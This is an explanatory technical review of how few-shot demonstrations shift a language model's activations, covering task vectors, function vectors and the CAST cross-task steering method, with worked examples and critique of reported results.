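# Shared activation shifts in in-context learning, and whether they transfer to new tasks

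## In-context learning, activation shifts and the claim to be tested

A language model does in-context learning when it adapts to a task from examples in its prompt, without any change to its weights. For example, if a prompt contains a few film reviews correctly labelled positive or negative, followed by an unlabelled review, the model will usually supply the missing label. Each example, an input together with its correct output, is called a demonstration. A few-shot prompt contains a few demonstrations and a zero-shot prompt contains none.

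Adding demonstrations to a prompt changes the model's activations, the numbers it computes on the way to its answer. An activation shift is the activations under the few-shot prompt minus those under the zero-shot prompt. Tang, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Cross-task Transfer of Large Language Models via Activation Steering*, proposed that these shifts are similar across tasks, so a shift recorded on a task with plenty of labelled data could improve the model's performance on a task with little.

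### One prompt, with and without demonstrations

*In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors* (Hendel, Geva and Globerson, 2023) gives a short example. Given the prompt "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →", a model answers "Yellow". The first two pairs are the demonstrations, and "Corn →" is the query. Without the demonstrations, "Corn →" could just as well be a request for the word's plural, its French translation or the word in capitals.

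The model splits the prompt into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or symbols such as the arrow. It turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. A token's vector after a given layer is called its hidden state. *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues, 2026) uses three Qwen3 models, whose hidden states have 2,560, 4,096 or 5,120 numbers, depending on the size of the model.

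The model computes its answer directly from only one hidden state, that of the last token after the last layer. Kwon, Choi and Sohn (2026) write out this final step in *Distributional Alignment as a Criterion for Designing Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*. The model multiplies the hidden state by a matrix to get a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function (exponentiate each score, then divide by the total) turns the scores into probabilities. So for "Yellow" to get the highest probability, the demonstrations have to change the hidden state at the final arrow.

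Each layer has a set of attention heads and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which is a small neural network. Each of these parts computes something from the vector it receives and adds the result back to that vector. The running sum is called the residual stream. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), an overview of research into the inner workings of language models, describes the residual stream at any layer as the input embeddings plus everything the heads and MLPs have added so far, leaving aside some rescaling between layers. Activation steering means adding a chosen vector to the hidden states while the model runs. This makes sense because the vector becomes one more term in the sum.

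An MLP works on one token position at a time. Attention heads also draw on earlier positions, as *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) explains, so they are the only route by which "Red" and "Green" can influence the final arrow. A head at the arrow gives every position i up to its own a score s_i, converts the scores into weights α_i that sum to one (softmax again), and outputs the weighted sum of the value vectors v_i, which it computes from the hidden states at those positions:

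u = Σ α_i v_i

All the weight has to fall on the query in the zero-shot prompt, but some of it can fall on the demonstrations in the few-shot prompt.

### The activation shift and its two parts

To obtain the activation shift for a task t, an experimenter picks a layer and a set of N queries, runs the model twice on each query, once with demonstrations and once without, and records the final token's hidden state both times. The shift is the average difference:

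d_t = (1/N) Σ [h_few-shot(x_i) − h_zero-shot(x_i)]

Horiba, Cho and Yakoh (2026) use this definition in *Task Vectors Can Be Linearly Decomposed into Interpretable and Controllable Components*. So do Tang and colleagues, who give each query its own set of similar demonstrations. Since both runs contain the same query, the subtraction removes much of what the word "corn" contributes by itself. Averaging then removes what is specific to individual queries. Horiba and colleagues call the difference a task vector, but Hendel and colleagues use the term for a whole hidden state taken from a few-shot prompt, with nothing subtracted.

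Suppose now that an experimenter has shifts for several tasks, all from the same layer of the same model. Each can be written as

d_t = g + s_t

where g, the common part, is the mean of all the shifts, and s_t, the task-specific part, is whatever remains for task t. *HiVe* (2026) makes the same split for a different object, learned prompts for a model that handles several tasks, and there too the shared part is the mean over tasks.

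Writing the equation down proves nothing, because any collection of vectors has a mean. What matters is how much of the shifts g accounts for. The task-specific parts sum to zero, so squared lengths add up neatly:

mean of ‖d_t‖² = ‖g‖² + mean of ‖s_t‖²

and ‖g‖² divided by the left-hand side is the share of the common part. Take two tasks and pretend that hidden states have only two numbers. If the shifts are (3, 1) and (3, −1), then g is (3, 0), and its share is 9/10. If they are (3, 1) and (1, −3), which are at right angles and so have no direction in common, g is (2, −1) and still has a share of one half. In general, T equally long shifts at right angles to each other give g a share of 1/T, so with five tasks a fifth of the squared length is what one would get from no agreement at all. The value of g also depends on which tasks go into the mean. Seven tasks that all end in a one-word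 label may share something that translation or arithmetic would not.

### Three claims

"Demonstrations cause a common shift" can mean at least three things, and evidence for one is easily taken as evidence for another.

The weakest claim is that g is large, meaning that shifts from different tasks point largely the same way. Evidence against this would be shifts that were close to perpendicular, or a share of g that stayed near 1/T as the experimenter added more varied tasks. A large g need not be useful, though. Later layers might not use it, or it might only reflect the longer prompt.

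A stronger claim is that adding g helps on tasks it was not taken from. To test this, the experimenter runs the target task zero-shot and replaces the hidden state h with h + λg, where λ sets the strength. The claim fails for that task if accuracy does not rise above the plain zero-shot prompt's. It is also weakened if a matched random control, a random vector of equal length added at the same place, raises accuracy as much, because the improvement then does not depend on the direction of g.

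An experimenter with a single source task, a, has only the sum d_a = g + s_a, so they add both parts to the target task. If the source is French-to-English translation and the target is Spanish-to-English, an improvement could come entirely from s_a, because the two tasks are so similar. Better evidence comes from source and target tasks with little in common, or from a g averaged over many tasks, excluding the target.

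The strongest claim is that in-context learning works mainly through g. One test is to subtract g from the hidden states of a few-shot run. If the model still answers about as well, g contributed little. Another test is to add g to a zero-shot run and measure how much of the gain from real demonstrations this recovers. A small fraction would count against the claim.

When only the demonstrations identify the task, the strong claim can be ruled out without an experiment. For example, the prompt "Corn →" with no instruction should produce "Yellow" in the colour task and "CORN" in the capital-letters task. The common part, g, is by definition the same vector for both tasks, so adding it to this prompt gives the same hidden state and therefore the same answer in both cases. The strong claim can hold only for prompts that already identify the task, through an instruction or the form of the question.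 This is a large and useful class of prompts, and it is the one Tang and colleagues have in mind, since in their formulation the model receives a definition of the target task along with the question.

These claims depend on each other less than their order suggests. A short g could still be effective if later layers are sensitive to its direction, and a long g could have no effect.

### Two rival views

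The average in d_t hides the differences between queries. For a single query x the full change is

h_few-shot(x) − h_zero-shot(x) = g + s_t + e_t(x)

where e_t(x) is what remains for that query and averages to zero over the task's queries. Most of the disagreement in this literature is about which of these terms does the work.

One rival view emphasizes s_t, holding that demonstrations write a different vector for each task and that this vector determines which task the model performs. Hendel and colleagues describe in-context learning as two steps. Early layers compress the demonstrations S into a vector θ(S) that does not depend on the query, and the remaining layers apply the rule in θ(S) to the query. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, trace a similar vector to a small number of attention heads. *Understanding Contextual Recall in Transformers*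 (2026) says such vectors encode abstract task information that is largely independent of the particular examples in the prompt. On this view, a common part may exist, but it contributes little to performing any one task. The view would be hard to defend if d_a, taken from one task, worked about as well on an unrelated task b as d_b does.

Different tasks often use the same attention heads, as *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models* (2026) points out, but this alone would not show that the tasks share an activation shift. What a head responds to and how its output affects later parts of the model may both change with the task. One head could add a "name the colour" vector in one prompt and a "use capitals" vector in the next.

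The other rival view is that no fixed vector will do, whether common or task-specific, because the effect of demonstrations depends on the query. Woo, Shin and Hwang (2026) make this objection in *Learn the Effects, Not the Examples*: the same demonstrations may influence different queries, and different tokens within a query, in different ways. The arithmetic of attention gives them a reason to expect it. Xiong, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Capturing In-Context Learning Dynamics with Task Operators*, split a head's output into what comes from the demonstrations and what comes from everything else. Let w be the fraction of attention weight that stays off the demonstrations, u′ the output the head would give if it could attend only to the rest of the prompt, and b the sum of α_i v_i over the demonstration tokens. Then

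u = w u′ + b

This holds exactly for every input, so letting the head attend to the demonstrations changes its output by b − (1 − w)u′. The query affects b, w and u′, because it helps set the attention scores, which determine w and the weights inside b, and u′ comes from the query's own tokens. The change is therefore different for a query that makes the head attend strongly to the demonstrations than for one that makes it attend weakly.

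Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, likewise define the change in an attention layer's output separately for each query token. Their clearest case is a simplified form of attention without the softmax. There each demonstration token y has a value vector v_y and a key vector k_y, the query token has a vector q_x, and the score is the dot product of k_y and q_x. The change works out as

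δ(x) = (Σ v_y k_yᵀ) q_x

The bracket is a matrix that depends only on the demonstrations, so in this setting it is the same for every query. The change in the output is this matrix times q_x, which varies with the query. Averaging the change over queries gives the change for the average q_x, which may work well for typical queries and badly for unusual ones.

This algebra doesn't show how large e_t(x) is in a real model. If w, b and u′ vary little between queries, a fixed vector may be a good approximation. The case for the query-dependent view would be much weaker if the changes for individual queries lay close to their mean, and if adding d_t to a zero-shot prompt recovered nearly all the benefit of the demonstrations even on tasks such as reversing a list, where the right output depends on every detail of the input.

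### Why the answer matters in practice

Demonstrations add computation to every query, and the computation for attention grows with the square of the prompt's length. With a query of 50 tokens and eight demonstrations of 50 tokens each, the prompt grows from 50 tokens to 450, and the number of token pairs that attention compares grows about 81-fold. The model can store its intermediate results for the demonstrations and reuse them, but, as Kwon and colleagues note, this takes up memory. Adding a stored vector to a hidden state takes almost no computation or memory.

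A shift taken from the target task's own demonstrations shortens the prompt just as well as the common part, g, but only if labelled demonstrations of that task exist. Many specialised tasks, and most of the world's languages, have few. In these cases g would have an advantage over a task-specific vector, because it could be taken from other tasks. For example, a hospital with a handful of labelled notes could use a shift taken from a large public dataset on another subject.

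The established ways of adapting a model each have a drawback in that situation. *From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) sorts them by what they change. Fine-tuning changes the weights by continuing the model's training on examples of the task. It needs data and computing power, and it can damage abilities the model already had. Prompting changes the input, and its results are sensitive to the wording and to the order of the examples. Steering changes the activations, and switching it off restores the original model. Another option is to put demonstrations from a data-rich task into the prompt for a data-poor one, but Tang and colleagues object that the outcome then depends heavily on the choice of examples, prompt template and source task. The prompt's maximum length also limits how many demonstrations fit, whereas an average over activation shifts can draw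 on all the labelled examples the source task has.

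## How demonstrations of one task become a vector

In the autumn of 2023, at least three groups separately found ways to store the effect of demonstrations in a vector and use it on a prompt without demonstrations. Their methods differ in where they read the activations, what they average and how they put the result back into the model. All three groups worked on one task at a time, so none looked for a part of the effect common to all tasks.

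### Task vectors

Hendel and colleagues wanted a vector that depends on the demonstrations but not on the query. They took it from the hidden state at the final arrow of the few-shot prompt. They used a dummy query in that prompt because attention heads at the arrow can also draw on the query. For the colour task, they would run the model on "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Plum →", where "Plum" is the dummy query, and record the last arrow's hidden state after some layer L. They would then run the model on "Corn →" alone and, at layer L, replace the arrow's hidden state with the recorded one. The remaining layers would run as usual and could still attend to "Corn". Each vector comes from a single prompt, with no averaging.

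L is chosen by testing different layers and keeping the one that gives the highest accuracy on a separate set of queries. In LLaMA models with 7, 13 and 30 billion parameters, the best layer was at a similar intermediate depth. This makes sense if the earliest layers have not yet gathered the information from the demonstrations and the last ones have too few layers after them to apply it.

The experiment covered 18 tasks with one-token answers and seven models. On average, the injected vector kept about 80–90% of the model's accuracy with real demonstrations, while the plain zero-shot prompt reached only 10–20%. For antonyms in LLaMA 13B, accuracy was 19% zero-shot, 74% with the vector and 80% with demonstrations. For English to French, it was 15%, 70% and 84%. Some results were much weaker than the average. In Pythia 2.8B, the smallest model, the English-to-French vector raised accuracy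 only from 16% to 28%, compared with 60% with demonstrations.

Some of the vectors are partly readable. Applying LLaMA 13B's final step directly to its French-to-English vector ranks "English" and "translate" among the twenty highest-scoring tokens, though neither word appears in the prompt. The same procedure on Pythia 12B gives mostly "in", "and", "the" and single letters. Pythia's vector still raised accuracy from 14% to 68%, so a vector can work without being readable in this way.

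Overwriting makes it hard to tell which part of the hidden state did the work. In the notation of the previous section, if x′ is the dummy query and x the real one, the edit changes the arrow's hidden state by

h_few-shot(x′) − h_zero-shot(x) = g + s_t + e_t(x′) + [h_zero-shot(x′) − h_zero-shot(x)]

The vector combines the common part g, the task-specific part s_t and the difference between two queries. For a bare prompt like "Corn →", g alone can't produce the full effect, so s_t must produce at least some of it.

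### Function vectors

Todd and colleagues first tried a similar method. They averaged the last token's hidden state over many antonym prompts, then added this average to the hidden state at layer 12 of GPT-J's 28 layers instead of overwriting it. With this addition, GPT-J produced the right antonym on 24.3% of zero-shot prompts. To get a more effective vector, they looked for the attention heads that carry the task information to the last token.

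First, they run the model on 100 prompts for a task t, each with ten demonstrations, and average the output of every head at the last token. Call this average ā_ℓj for head j in layer ℓ. Next they make shuffled-label prompts, in which "hot → cold, up → down" might become "hot → down, up → cold". The format and the words are the same, but the pairs no longer demonstrate the task. Then they run the model on a shuffled prompt p̃, replace one head's output with its average from the intact prompts, and measure how much the probability of the correct answer y rises. This is the head's causal indirect effect:

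CIE(ℓ, j) = P(y | p̃, with head output set to ā_ℓj) − P(y | p̃)

Suppose the query is "dark" and the model gives "light" a probability of 0.10 after the shuffled demonstrations. If replacing one head's output raises that probability to 0.14, the head's effect on this prompt is 0.04.

They average the effect over 25 shuffled prompts per task and, for GPT-J, over 18 tasks, and keep the heads with the highest averages. This set, A, has 10 of GPT-J's 448 heads, or 100 of the 5,120 in Llama 2 70B. It is the same for every task. Only the heads' average outputs differ, and their sum is the function vector:

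v_t = Σ ā_ℓj, summed over the heads in A

The heads sit in different layers, but their outputs can plausibly be summed because they all write to the same residual stream. The experimenters add v_t to the last token's hidden state at one layer, about a third of the way through the model (layer 9 in GPT-J).

Using shuffled prompts helps the search find heads that carry task-specific information. These prompts already have the question-and-answer format, the length and the right kind of output words, so replacing the output of a head that carries only this information does not improve the model's answer. The chosen heads may still output something common to all tasks, since the method subtracts nothing from their averages.

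Across six tasks, adding the function vector raised GPT-J's zero-shot accuracy from 5.5% to 57.5%, while adding the average hidden state at the same layer raised it to only 9.5%. In Llama 2 70B, the function vector raised accuracy from 8.2% to 83.8%. Results varied by task. The antonym vector reached 48.2%, the English-to-French vector 44.7%, and the present-to-past-tense vector only 19.7%. These tests used only queries that the model answers correctly with ten demonstrations, so the percentages are best read as the share of few-shot ability that the vector recovers. Removing this filter barely changed GPT-J's results.

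The vectors also work in ordinary sentences. GPT-J completes 'The word "daily" means' with "every day", but with "tous les jours" when the English-French vector is added.

Todd and colleagues conclude that a function vector triggers a computation in later layers, rather than containing the answer or a fixed step from question to answer. A fixed step can't work for antonyms. If adding v to the vector for "big" gave the vector for "small", then adding v to "small" would have to give "big", since antonyms work in both directions. Adding v twice would then change nothing, which is possible only if v is zero. Function vectors also have almost no effect when added in the last layers, where a direct push toward the answer should still work. And when the researchers built a vector with the same top 100 output words as the antonym vector, it reached only 4.8% accuracy. Matching the whole vocabulary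 raised accuracy to 39.6%, still below the original vector's.

They also tested whether function vectors can be added and subtracted, which matters for any attempt to split them into a common and a specific part. Take the task of naming the capital of the last country in a list. They composed a vector for it from three others:

(copy the last item) + (capital of the first item) − (copy the first item)

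This vector arithmetic gave GPT-J 60% accuracy, compared with 15% for a vector extracted from the task itself and 32% for ten demonstrations. But the same method gave only 6% accuracy on translating the last word into French, compared with 45% for demonstrations.

### In-context vectors

In-context vectors, which Sheng Liu and colleagues introduced in November 2023, don't require a few-shot prompt. The method runs the model separately on the input and the output of each demonstration and records the last token's hidden state at every layer. It subtracts the input's states from the output's and takes the main direction of these differences (their first principal component) as the vector. When the model answers a new query, the method adds a scaled copy of the vector at every layer and token position, then restores each hidden state to its original length.

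*Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (Dong, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) mentions in-context vectors alongside task vectors and function vectors as concurrent work. But an in-context vector comes from comparing an input with its output, such as a rude sentence with its polite version, so it is not an activation shift. That difference may be useful for making text polite, but it doesn't measure what demonstrations do to the model, so evidence about in-context vectors can't simply stand in for evidence about activation shifts.

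### When and where the vectors form

In *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models*, Li, Campbell and colleagues (2025) tested which tokens in a prompt carry a task representation that transfers to a zero-shot prompt. They used Gemma 3 models of 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters and prompts of the form "Q: … A: …". They took hidden states from the colon just before the answer and from the other format tokens, such as the "Q" and the line break, and copied each into the matching position of a zero-shot prompt. Only the state from the final colon reliably transferred the task, and for most tasks the other tokens gave an accuracy close to zero. They found, then, that the models do not build up this representation steadily as they read the demonstrations.

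However, the other tokens do carry information about the task. Given nearly any format token after the first full example, a simple linear classifier could tell almost perfectly which of 14 tasks the prompt demonstrated. A hidden state can therefore contain information about the task without producing the behaviour when copied elsewhere, so when comparing activation shifts, a pattern that is easy to detect may have no effect on the answer.

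Vectors from the final colon improved as the number of demonstrations rose to 32, roughly in step with few-shot accuracy. On two counting tasks, however, the vector recovered less than half of few-shot accuracy even with 32 demonstrations. When a prompt called for a longer answer covering several different tasks in a row, the vector usually enabled the model to do only the first. The model formed further vectors at the commas before the later answers, but copying those alone did not restore the full ability either.

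In *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, Yang, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers from scratch to study how such vectors arise during training. In their main task, each prompt has its own hidden list of six weights, w. Each demonstration pairs an input x with the number w · x, and the model has to predict this number for a new x. Copying a hidden state from a three-layer model into a zero-shot prompt reduced the mean squared error to about 0.25, compared with about 1.2 for random guessing. The second layer usually worked best.

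This result depended on the prompt format. It appeared when the prompt began with a placeholder token and had nothing between each input and its output. When an arrow-like token separated them, as in Hendel and colleagues' prompts, the researchers found no sign of a task vector. They suggest that the arrow works in large language models because those models have learned its meaning from text, which a small model trained only on number pairs has not.

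In deeper models, the task information was more spread out across layers. In an eight-layer model, injecting a hidden state gave results barely better than chance, even though the model learned well from demonstrations in its prompt. At least in these small models, in-context learning can work without a single vector that this method can extract.

Yang and colleagues then trained models to form one. Ordinary training penalises errors on prompts with demonstrations. They added a second penalty for errors on a zero-shot prompt after copying in a hidden state τ from a chosen layer:

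loss = error(with demonstrations) + error(zero-shot, with τ copied in)

When the chosen layer was in the middle or later part of the model, the copied vector now worked almost as well as demonstrations. Accuracy with demonstrations stayed about the same, so these models didn't need a strong task vector for ordinary few-shot prompts. But the new models often did better on unfamiliar prompts, such as ones where the task changes partway through, so a strong task vector may still be useful.

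### The rank-one limit

Dong and colleagues proposed that an injected task vector acts like a single demonstration, blended from all the real ones. They worked this out for transformers with linear attention, the simplified form without the softmax. Let the demonstrations be pairs (x_i, y_i), and let β_i be the weight of each pair in the blend. The task vector then holds a blended input x̄ = Σ β_i x_i and a blended output ȳ = Σ β_i y_i. In the simplest case, from this one artificial pair the model estimates the rule as the matrix W = ȳ x̄ᵀ, up to a constant, and its answer to a query x is

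W x = ȳ (x̄ · x)

The quantity in brackets is a single number, so the answer is always a multiple of ȳ, and the query affects only the size and sign of that multiple. A matrix with this property has rank one. Ordinary demonstrations are less restrictive because each contributes its own term y_i x_iᵀ, and the sum of several terms can give answers in several directions.

A rank-one rule W can swap two vectors x and y only if y = x, which is copying, or y = −x, which is reversing the sign. In a swap, W turns x into y and y into x. All of W's outputs lie on one line, so y must be a multiple of x, say y = cx. Applying W twice multiplies x by c² and has to give back x, so c is 1 or −1.

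The researchers tested the prediction on Llama 7B with what they call bijection tasks, which mix a task with its inverse in one prompt, as in "a → A, B → b, c → C, D →". Each query still has one correct answer, but the model has to choose correctly between the task and its inverse. The table gives accuracy in percent, first with ten demonstrations and then with a task vector.

| Pair | First to second | Second to first | Both mixed |
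|---|---|---|---|
| Lowercase and uppercase | 100 / 91 | 100 / 99 | 100 / 55 |
| English and French | 83 / 84 | 82 / 70 | 54 / 35 |
| Present tense and gerund | 99 / 95 | 100 / 97 | 80 / 41 |
| Singular and plural | 88 / 78 | 94 / 89 | 76 / 51 |

Letter case is the clearest example. The model makes no mistakes with demonstrations, but with the vector it gets the letter right and the case wrong about half the time. The translation result is harder to interpret because the model performs poorly on the mixed task even with demonstrations. The two exceptions were copying, with 98% accuracy using the vector and 100% using demonstrations, and antonyms, with 73% and 83%. This fits the theory if an antonym's vector is roughly the negative of the original word's vector.

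The proof applies to linear attention, and the evidence for real language models comes from these experiments. Todd and colleagues found that a vector can trigger a nonlinear computation, so a single vector might be able to trigger a ready-made "swap the case" computation if a model had one. The failure could instead mean that Llama 7B lacks one, or that the hidden state after a mixed prompt is a blend of the two one-way tasks. More vectors help somewhat. On mixed tasks with four demonstrations, Llama 13B scored 67.2% normally, 70.4% with one task vector injected at the final arrow, and 72.5% with vectors at every arrow.

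Even if the limit holds in general, it matters less for a common shift, which would go into prompts that already state the task.

### Inducing a behaviour and explaining it

If injecting a vector makes a model do a task, the vector is sufficient for that task, at least in that model and up to the accuracy it reaches. This doesn't show that the vector is necessary, meaning that the model would fail without it even when given real demonstrations. It also doesn't show that the model normally uses the vector, meaning that demonstrations produce it in an unedited run and later layers use it to determine the task. Only necessity and normal use would help explain in-context learning.

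None of the experiments above removed the vector from a few-shot run to test whether it is necessary, and Yang and colleagues' results with eight-layer models suggest that it isn't always necessary.

There is some evidence that models use the task vector in normal operation. Hendel and colleagues gave models demonstrations of one task and injected the vector of another. With "next letter" demonstrations, the model was right 92% of the time without the injection, but when they injected the "to uppercase" vector, it gave the uppercase letter in 77% of cases. With past-tense demonstrations and a gerund vector, it gave the gerund in 95% of cases. The demonstrations were still in the prompt, so later layers could have used them, but mostly did not. This suggests that those layers normally take the task from the arrow's hidden state. But the injection also erased whatever the demonstrations had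 written there, which favored the injected task, and the experiment covered only three pairs of tasks.

Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, tested this more directly. To start with a case where the right answer was known, they first fine-tuned a model to track a state through a series of moves and write it down after each one. They then changed one part of the state inside the model without changing the written text. If the model computes from this internal value, it should apply the next move to the changed state, and it did so 80% and 91% of the time in the two versions of the task. After edits in random directions, it did so about 2% of the time. When the researchers changed the next move, the result changed accordingly, so the edit had not just pushed the model toward a fixed answer.

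Translation and verb tenses have no such known update rule, so the test for function vectors was weaker. Each query was run once after correct demonstrations and once after shuffled ones, and the natural change was the difference between the final token's hidden states in the two runs. If a function vector recreates what the model naturally computes at that layer, copying the hidden state from the correct run into the shuffled run should also work, and so should adding the function vector scaled down to the size of the natural change.

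Neither worked. The table shows how far each edit moved the model toward the right answer in the shuffled run, for the present-to-past-tense task in Qwen2.5-7B and the English-to-Spanish task in Llama 3.1 8B. An edit scores 1 if it has the same effect as copying the natural hidden state at the chosen layer and every later layer.

| Edit at one layer | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Natural hidden state | 0.014 | −0.015 |
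| Function vector, natural size | 0.007 | 0.017 |
| Function vector, full size | 0.544 | 0.824 |
| Another task's function vector, same length | 0.665 | −0.028 |
| Random vector, same length | 0.175 | −0.316 |

At full size, the function vectors were 77 times as long as the typical natural change in Qwen and 26 times as long in Llama. They worked without restoring the hidden state that correct demonstrations produce at that point.

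Shih and colleagues also added the vector at its usual layer and subtracted it at a later one. In all 14 cases, the task-specific effect disappeared unless the subtraction came late in the network. If the layers in between had already turned the vector into a lasting representation of the task, the effect should have survived the earlier subtractions too.

These results do not rule out a natural task vector elsewhere in the model. The heads that supplied the function vectors all lie deeper than the edited layer, so the natural hidden state at that layer may not yet have contained the task information. Hendel and colleagues got good results from copying a single hidden state at the layer they chose because copying worked best there. Both findings could be right if the task information arrives in the middle layers and a very large edit at an earlier layer produces the same answer in a different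 way. The natural change here also differs from the activation shift d_t because it compares correct with shuffled demonstrations, which leaves out most of the effect of simply having demonstrations. That omitted effect could well include a common part.

In Llama, only the right task's vector helped. In Qwen, another task's vector did at least as well as the right one, while a random vector did much worse. The two tasks' vectors may have a useful part in common, which would explain the Qwen result. But the experiment tested only one task and one layer per model, and the added vector was 77 times the natural size, so the result could also be a peculiarity of how Qwen responds to large disturbances.

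## The experiment that proposed a shift common to all tasks

Tang and colleagues asked whether demonstrations of different tasks change a model in the same way, a question the groups of 2023 had not addressed. Two observations persuaded them that the change is the same across tasks, and they built a method on this idea, Cross-task Activation Steering Transfer (CAST). Conditional Activation Steering, an unrelated method with the same abbreviation, adds a vector only when the hidden state is similar enough to a stored "condition" vector, as *Don't Lose Focus* (2026) explains.

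### Higher entropy and parallel lines

The first observation concerns how varied the hidden states are. Take the final token's hidden states for N queries, work out the dot product of every pair, and arrange the results in an N × N matrix. Its eigenvalues show how the states' total squared length is spread over a set of perpendicular directions. If p_i is the i-th eigenvalue divided by the sum of them all, the matrix entropy is

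S = −Σ p_i log p_i

The entropy is zero when all the states lie on one line, and highest when they are equally long and at right angles to each other. Tang and colleagues found that the entropy was higher with demonstrations than without in almost every layer, with a peak in the middle layers. They take this to mean that the model encodes richer and more diverse features when it is given demonstrations.

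That may be so, but it has little bearing on whether the shift is common to all tasks. Suppose two queries have the hidden states (1, 0) and (0, 1), which gives an entropy of log 2, or about 0.69. Adding (2, 2) to both gives (3, 2) and (2, 3), which point in nearly the same direction, and the entropy falls to 0.16. A common shift can also raise the entropy if it cancels a component the states already shared. So a rise in entropy is compatible with a shift that has a large common part, a small one or none.

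CAST depends on the second observation. Tang and colleagues plotted hidden states from a source task and a target task, with demonstrations (few-shot) and without them (zero-shot), using t-SNE, a method for displaying high-dimensional data in two dimensions. Within each task, the zero-shot and few-shot states formed separate clusters. The lines from the zero-shot cluster to the few-shot cluster were nearly parallel for the two tasks, and the researchers concluded that demonstrations add information in a consistent direction. But t-SNE is designed to keep neighbouring points together and does not preserve directions, so parallel lines in the plot don't show that the shifts are parallel inside the model.

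### How CAST works

CAST first chooses 20 examples from the source task. An embedding model turns each example into a vector, and CAST links examples with similar vectors into a network. It then scores each candidate on influence and diversity. To measure influence, it simulates a signal that starts at the candidate and passes from each example to its neighbours with a probability equal to their similarity. The influence score I is the average number of examples the signal reaches over 20 simulations. To encourage diversity, a penalty P counts the already chosen examples near the candidate, with less weight for those further away. CAST adds the candidate with the highest I − 0.2P to the set, then repeats the scoring until it has 20 examples.

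The published settings for this step are puzzling. The number of links from each example is a multiplier times its average similarity to the others times the number of other examples, and the reported multiplier is 20. With an average similarity of 0.3 and 1,000 examples, the formula gives almost 6,000 links per example, but there are only 999 other examples. Every example would be connected to every other, so P would be the same for all candidates and I would be nearly the same. Perhaps the experimenters used the multiplier in some other way. The discrepancy probably matters little, since they report that changing these settings had only a minor effect on accuracy, although choosing the examples at random did worse than their method.

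CAST computes the source task's activation shift, d_a, using these 20 examples as queries. Besides g and s_a, the shift contains some noise, because averaging 20 examples reduces the random differences between them only by a factor of √20, or about 4.5. Tang and colleagues found that accuracy kept rising as they used more source examples, as one would expect if the average were becoming less noisy.

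In a task where a model follows a path through a graph, Matsutani and colleagues found that an activation shift was nearly at right angles to the kind of task vector Hendel and colleagues used. The comparison isn't exact, because they averaged the shift over positions inside the query but took the task vector from the token just before the answer. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that findings about task vectors also apply to shifts.

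When the model answers a question from the target task, CAST adds d_a to the last token's hidden state at one layer, with a strength λ of 1. A smaller λ helped less, and a larger one disrupted the model. At λ = 1, the added vector is as long as the average change that real demonstrations caused in the source task. Its length is therefore more natural than that of the function vectors in Shih and colleagues' experiment, which were far longer than the natural change.

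Tang and colleagues chose the layer that gave the best accuracy on a validation set, and layers in the middle of the model did best. They don't say whether the validation questions came from the source task or the target task. If the questions came from the target task, CAST used labelled target examples that the zero-shot prompt did not have, and when such examples are really scarce, there might not be enough to choose a layer reliably.

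### Gains on five target tasks

The main experiment used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an 8-billion-parameter model. The seven source tasks were answering school science questions (ARC-Easy), yes-or-no questions about a passage (BoolQ) and common-sense questions (Commonsense-QA); classifying news by topic (AG-news) and film reviews by sentiment (SST2); and judging whether one sentence follows from another (MNLI) and whether two questions are duplicates (QQP). The five target tasks were answering harder science questions (ARC-Challenge), other science questions (SciQ), medical entrance exam questions (MedMCQA) and questions about social situations (Social-i-QA), and classifying financial news by sentiment (Financial Phrasebank). Each target task had 500 test questions.

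Most of this design comes from *Language Models can Exploit Cross-Task In-context Learning for Data-Scarce Novel Tasks* (Chatterjee, Tanwar and colleagues, 2024), which put demonstrations of one task in the prompt for another. It used the same five target tasks, but ten source tasks. Tang and colleagues left out three of the sources, including the only two in which the answer is a sequence of tags, one for each word. Those two had been the hardest to transfer from. With tagging demonstrations, LLaMA-2 7B got about 1% of the Financial Phrasebank questions right, compared with 34% without any demonstrations. The seven remaining sources all have a short label as the answer, so the experiment covers a narrower range of tasks than the idea of a universal shift suggests.

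For comparison, the researchers also put source demonstrations directly into the prompt, choosing them at random, by similarity to the question, or for diversity. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over the seven sources. For prompting, it shows the best of the three methods for each target. The last column gives CAST's lowest and highest scores across sources.

| Target task | Zero-shot | Best cross-task prompting | CAST | CAST range |
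|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 79.4 | 80.0 | 82.0 | 81.2–83.8 |
| Financial Phrasebank | 78.4 | 77.5 | 82.7 | 80.2–86.4 |
| MedMCQA | 53.8 | 57.0 | 59.7 | 57.8–62.2 |
| SciQ | 91.2 | 91.6 | 94.6 | 94.2–95.0 |
| Social-i-QA | 69.4 | 69.7 | 72.5 | 71.6–73.6 |

(The published SciQ average for CAST is 94.7, but the seven scores behind it average 94.6.)

Cross-task prompting is a weak baseline here. On four of the five targets, even its best version is within a point of the zero-shot score. Tang and colleagues explain that demonstrations from a dissimilar task can add noise and lower accuracy, and give ARC-Easy to MedMCQA as an example. But in their results for that pair, all three prompting methods beat the zero-shot score of 53.8%, with 54.2%, 57.4% and 59.0%.

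CAST came first on 33 of the 35 pairs of tasks and tied on the other two, although they write that it beat every baseline on every pair. They repeated the experiment with the base version of the same Llama model, which has no instruction training, and with both versions of Qwen2.5-7B. Across all 140 combinations of model, source and target, CAST beat the zero-shot prompt every time and fell behind the best prompting method three times.

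How much of this could be chance? With 500 questions and an accuracy near 80%, the standard error is

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 500) ≈ 0.018

or 1.8 percentage points. Three of the seven sources raised ARC-Challenge accuracy by exactly 1.8 points, which is nine more correct answers out of 500. Both methods answered the same questions, so the uncertainty in the difference depends on how many answers changed. If CAST corrected nine answers and spoiled none, the gain is fairly secure. If it corrected 40 and spoiled 31, the standard error of the difference is about 1.7 points, and the gain could easily be luck. Tang and colleagues give neither these counts nor error bars.

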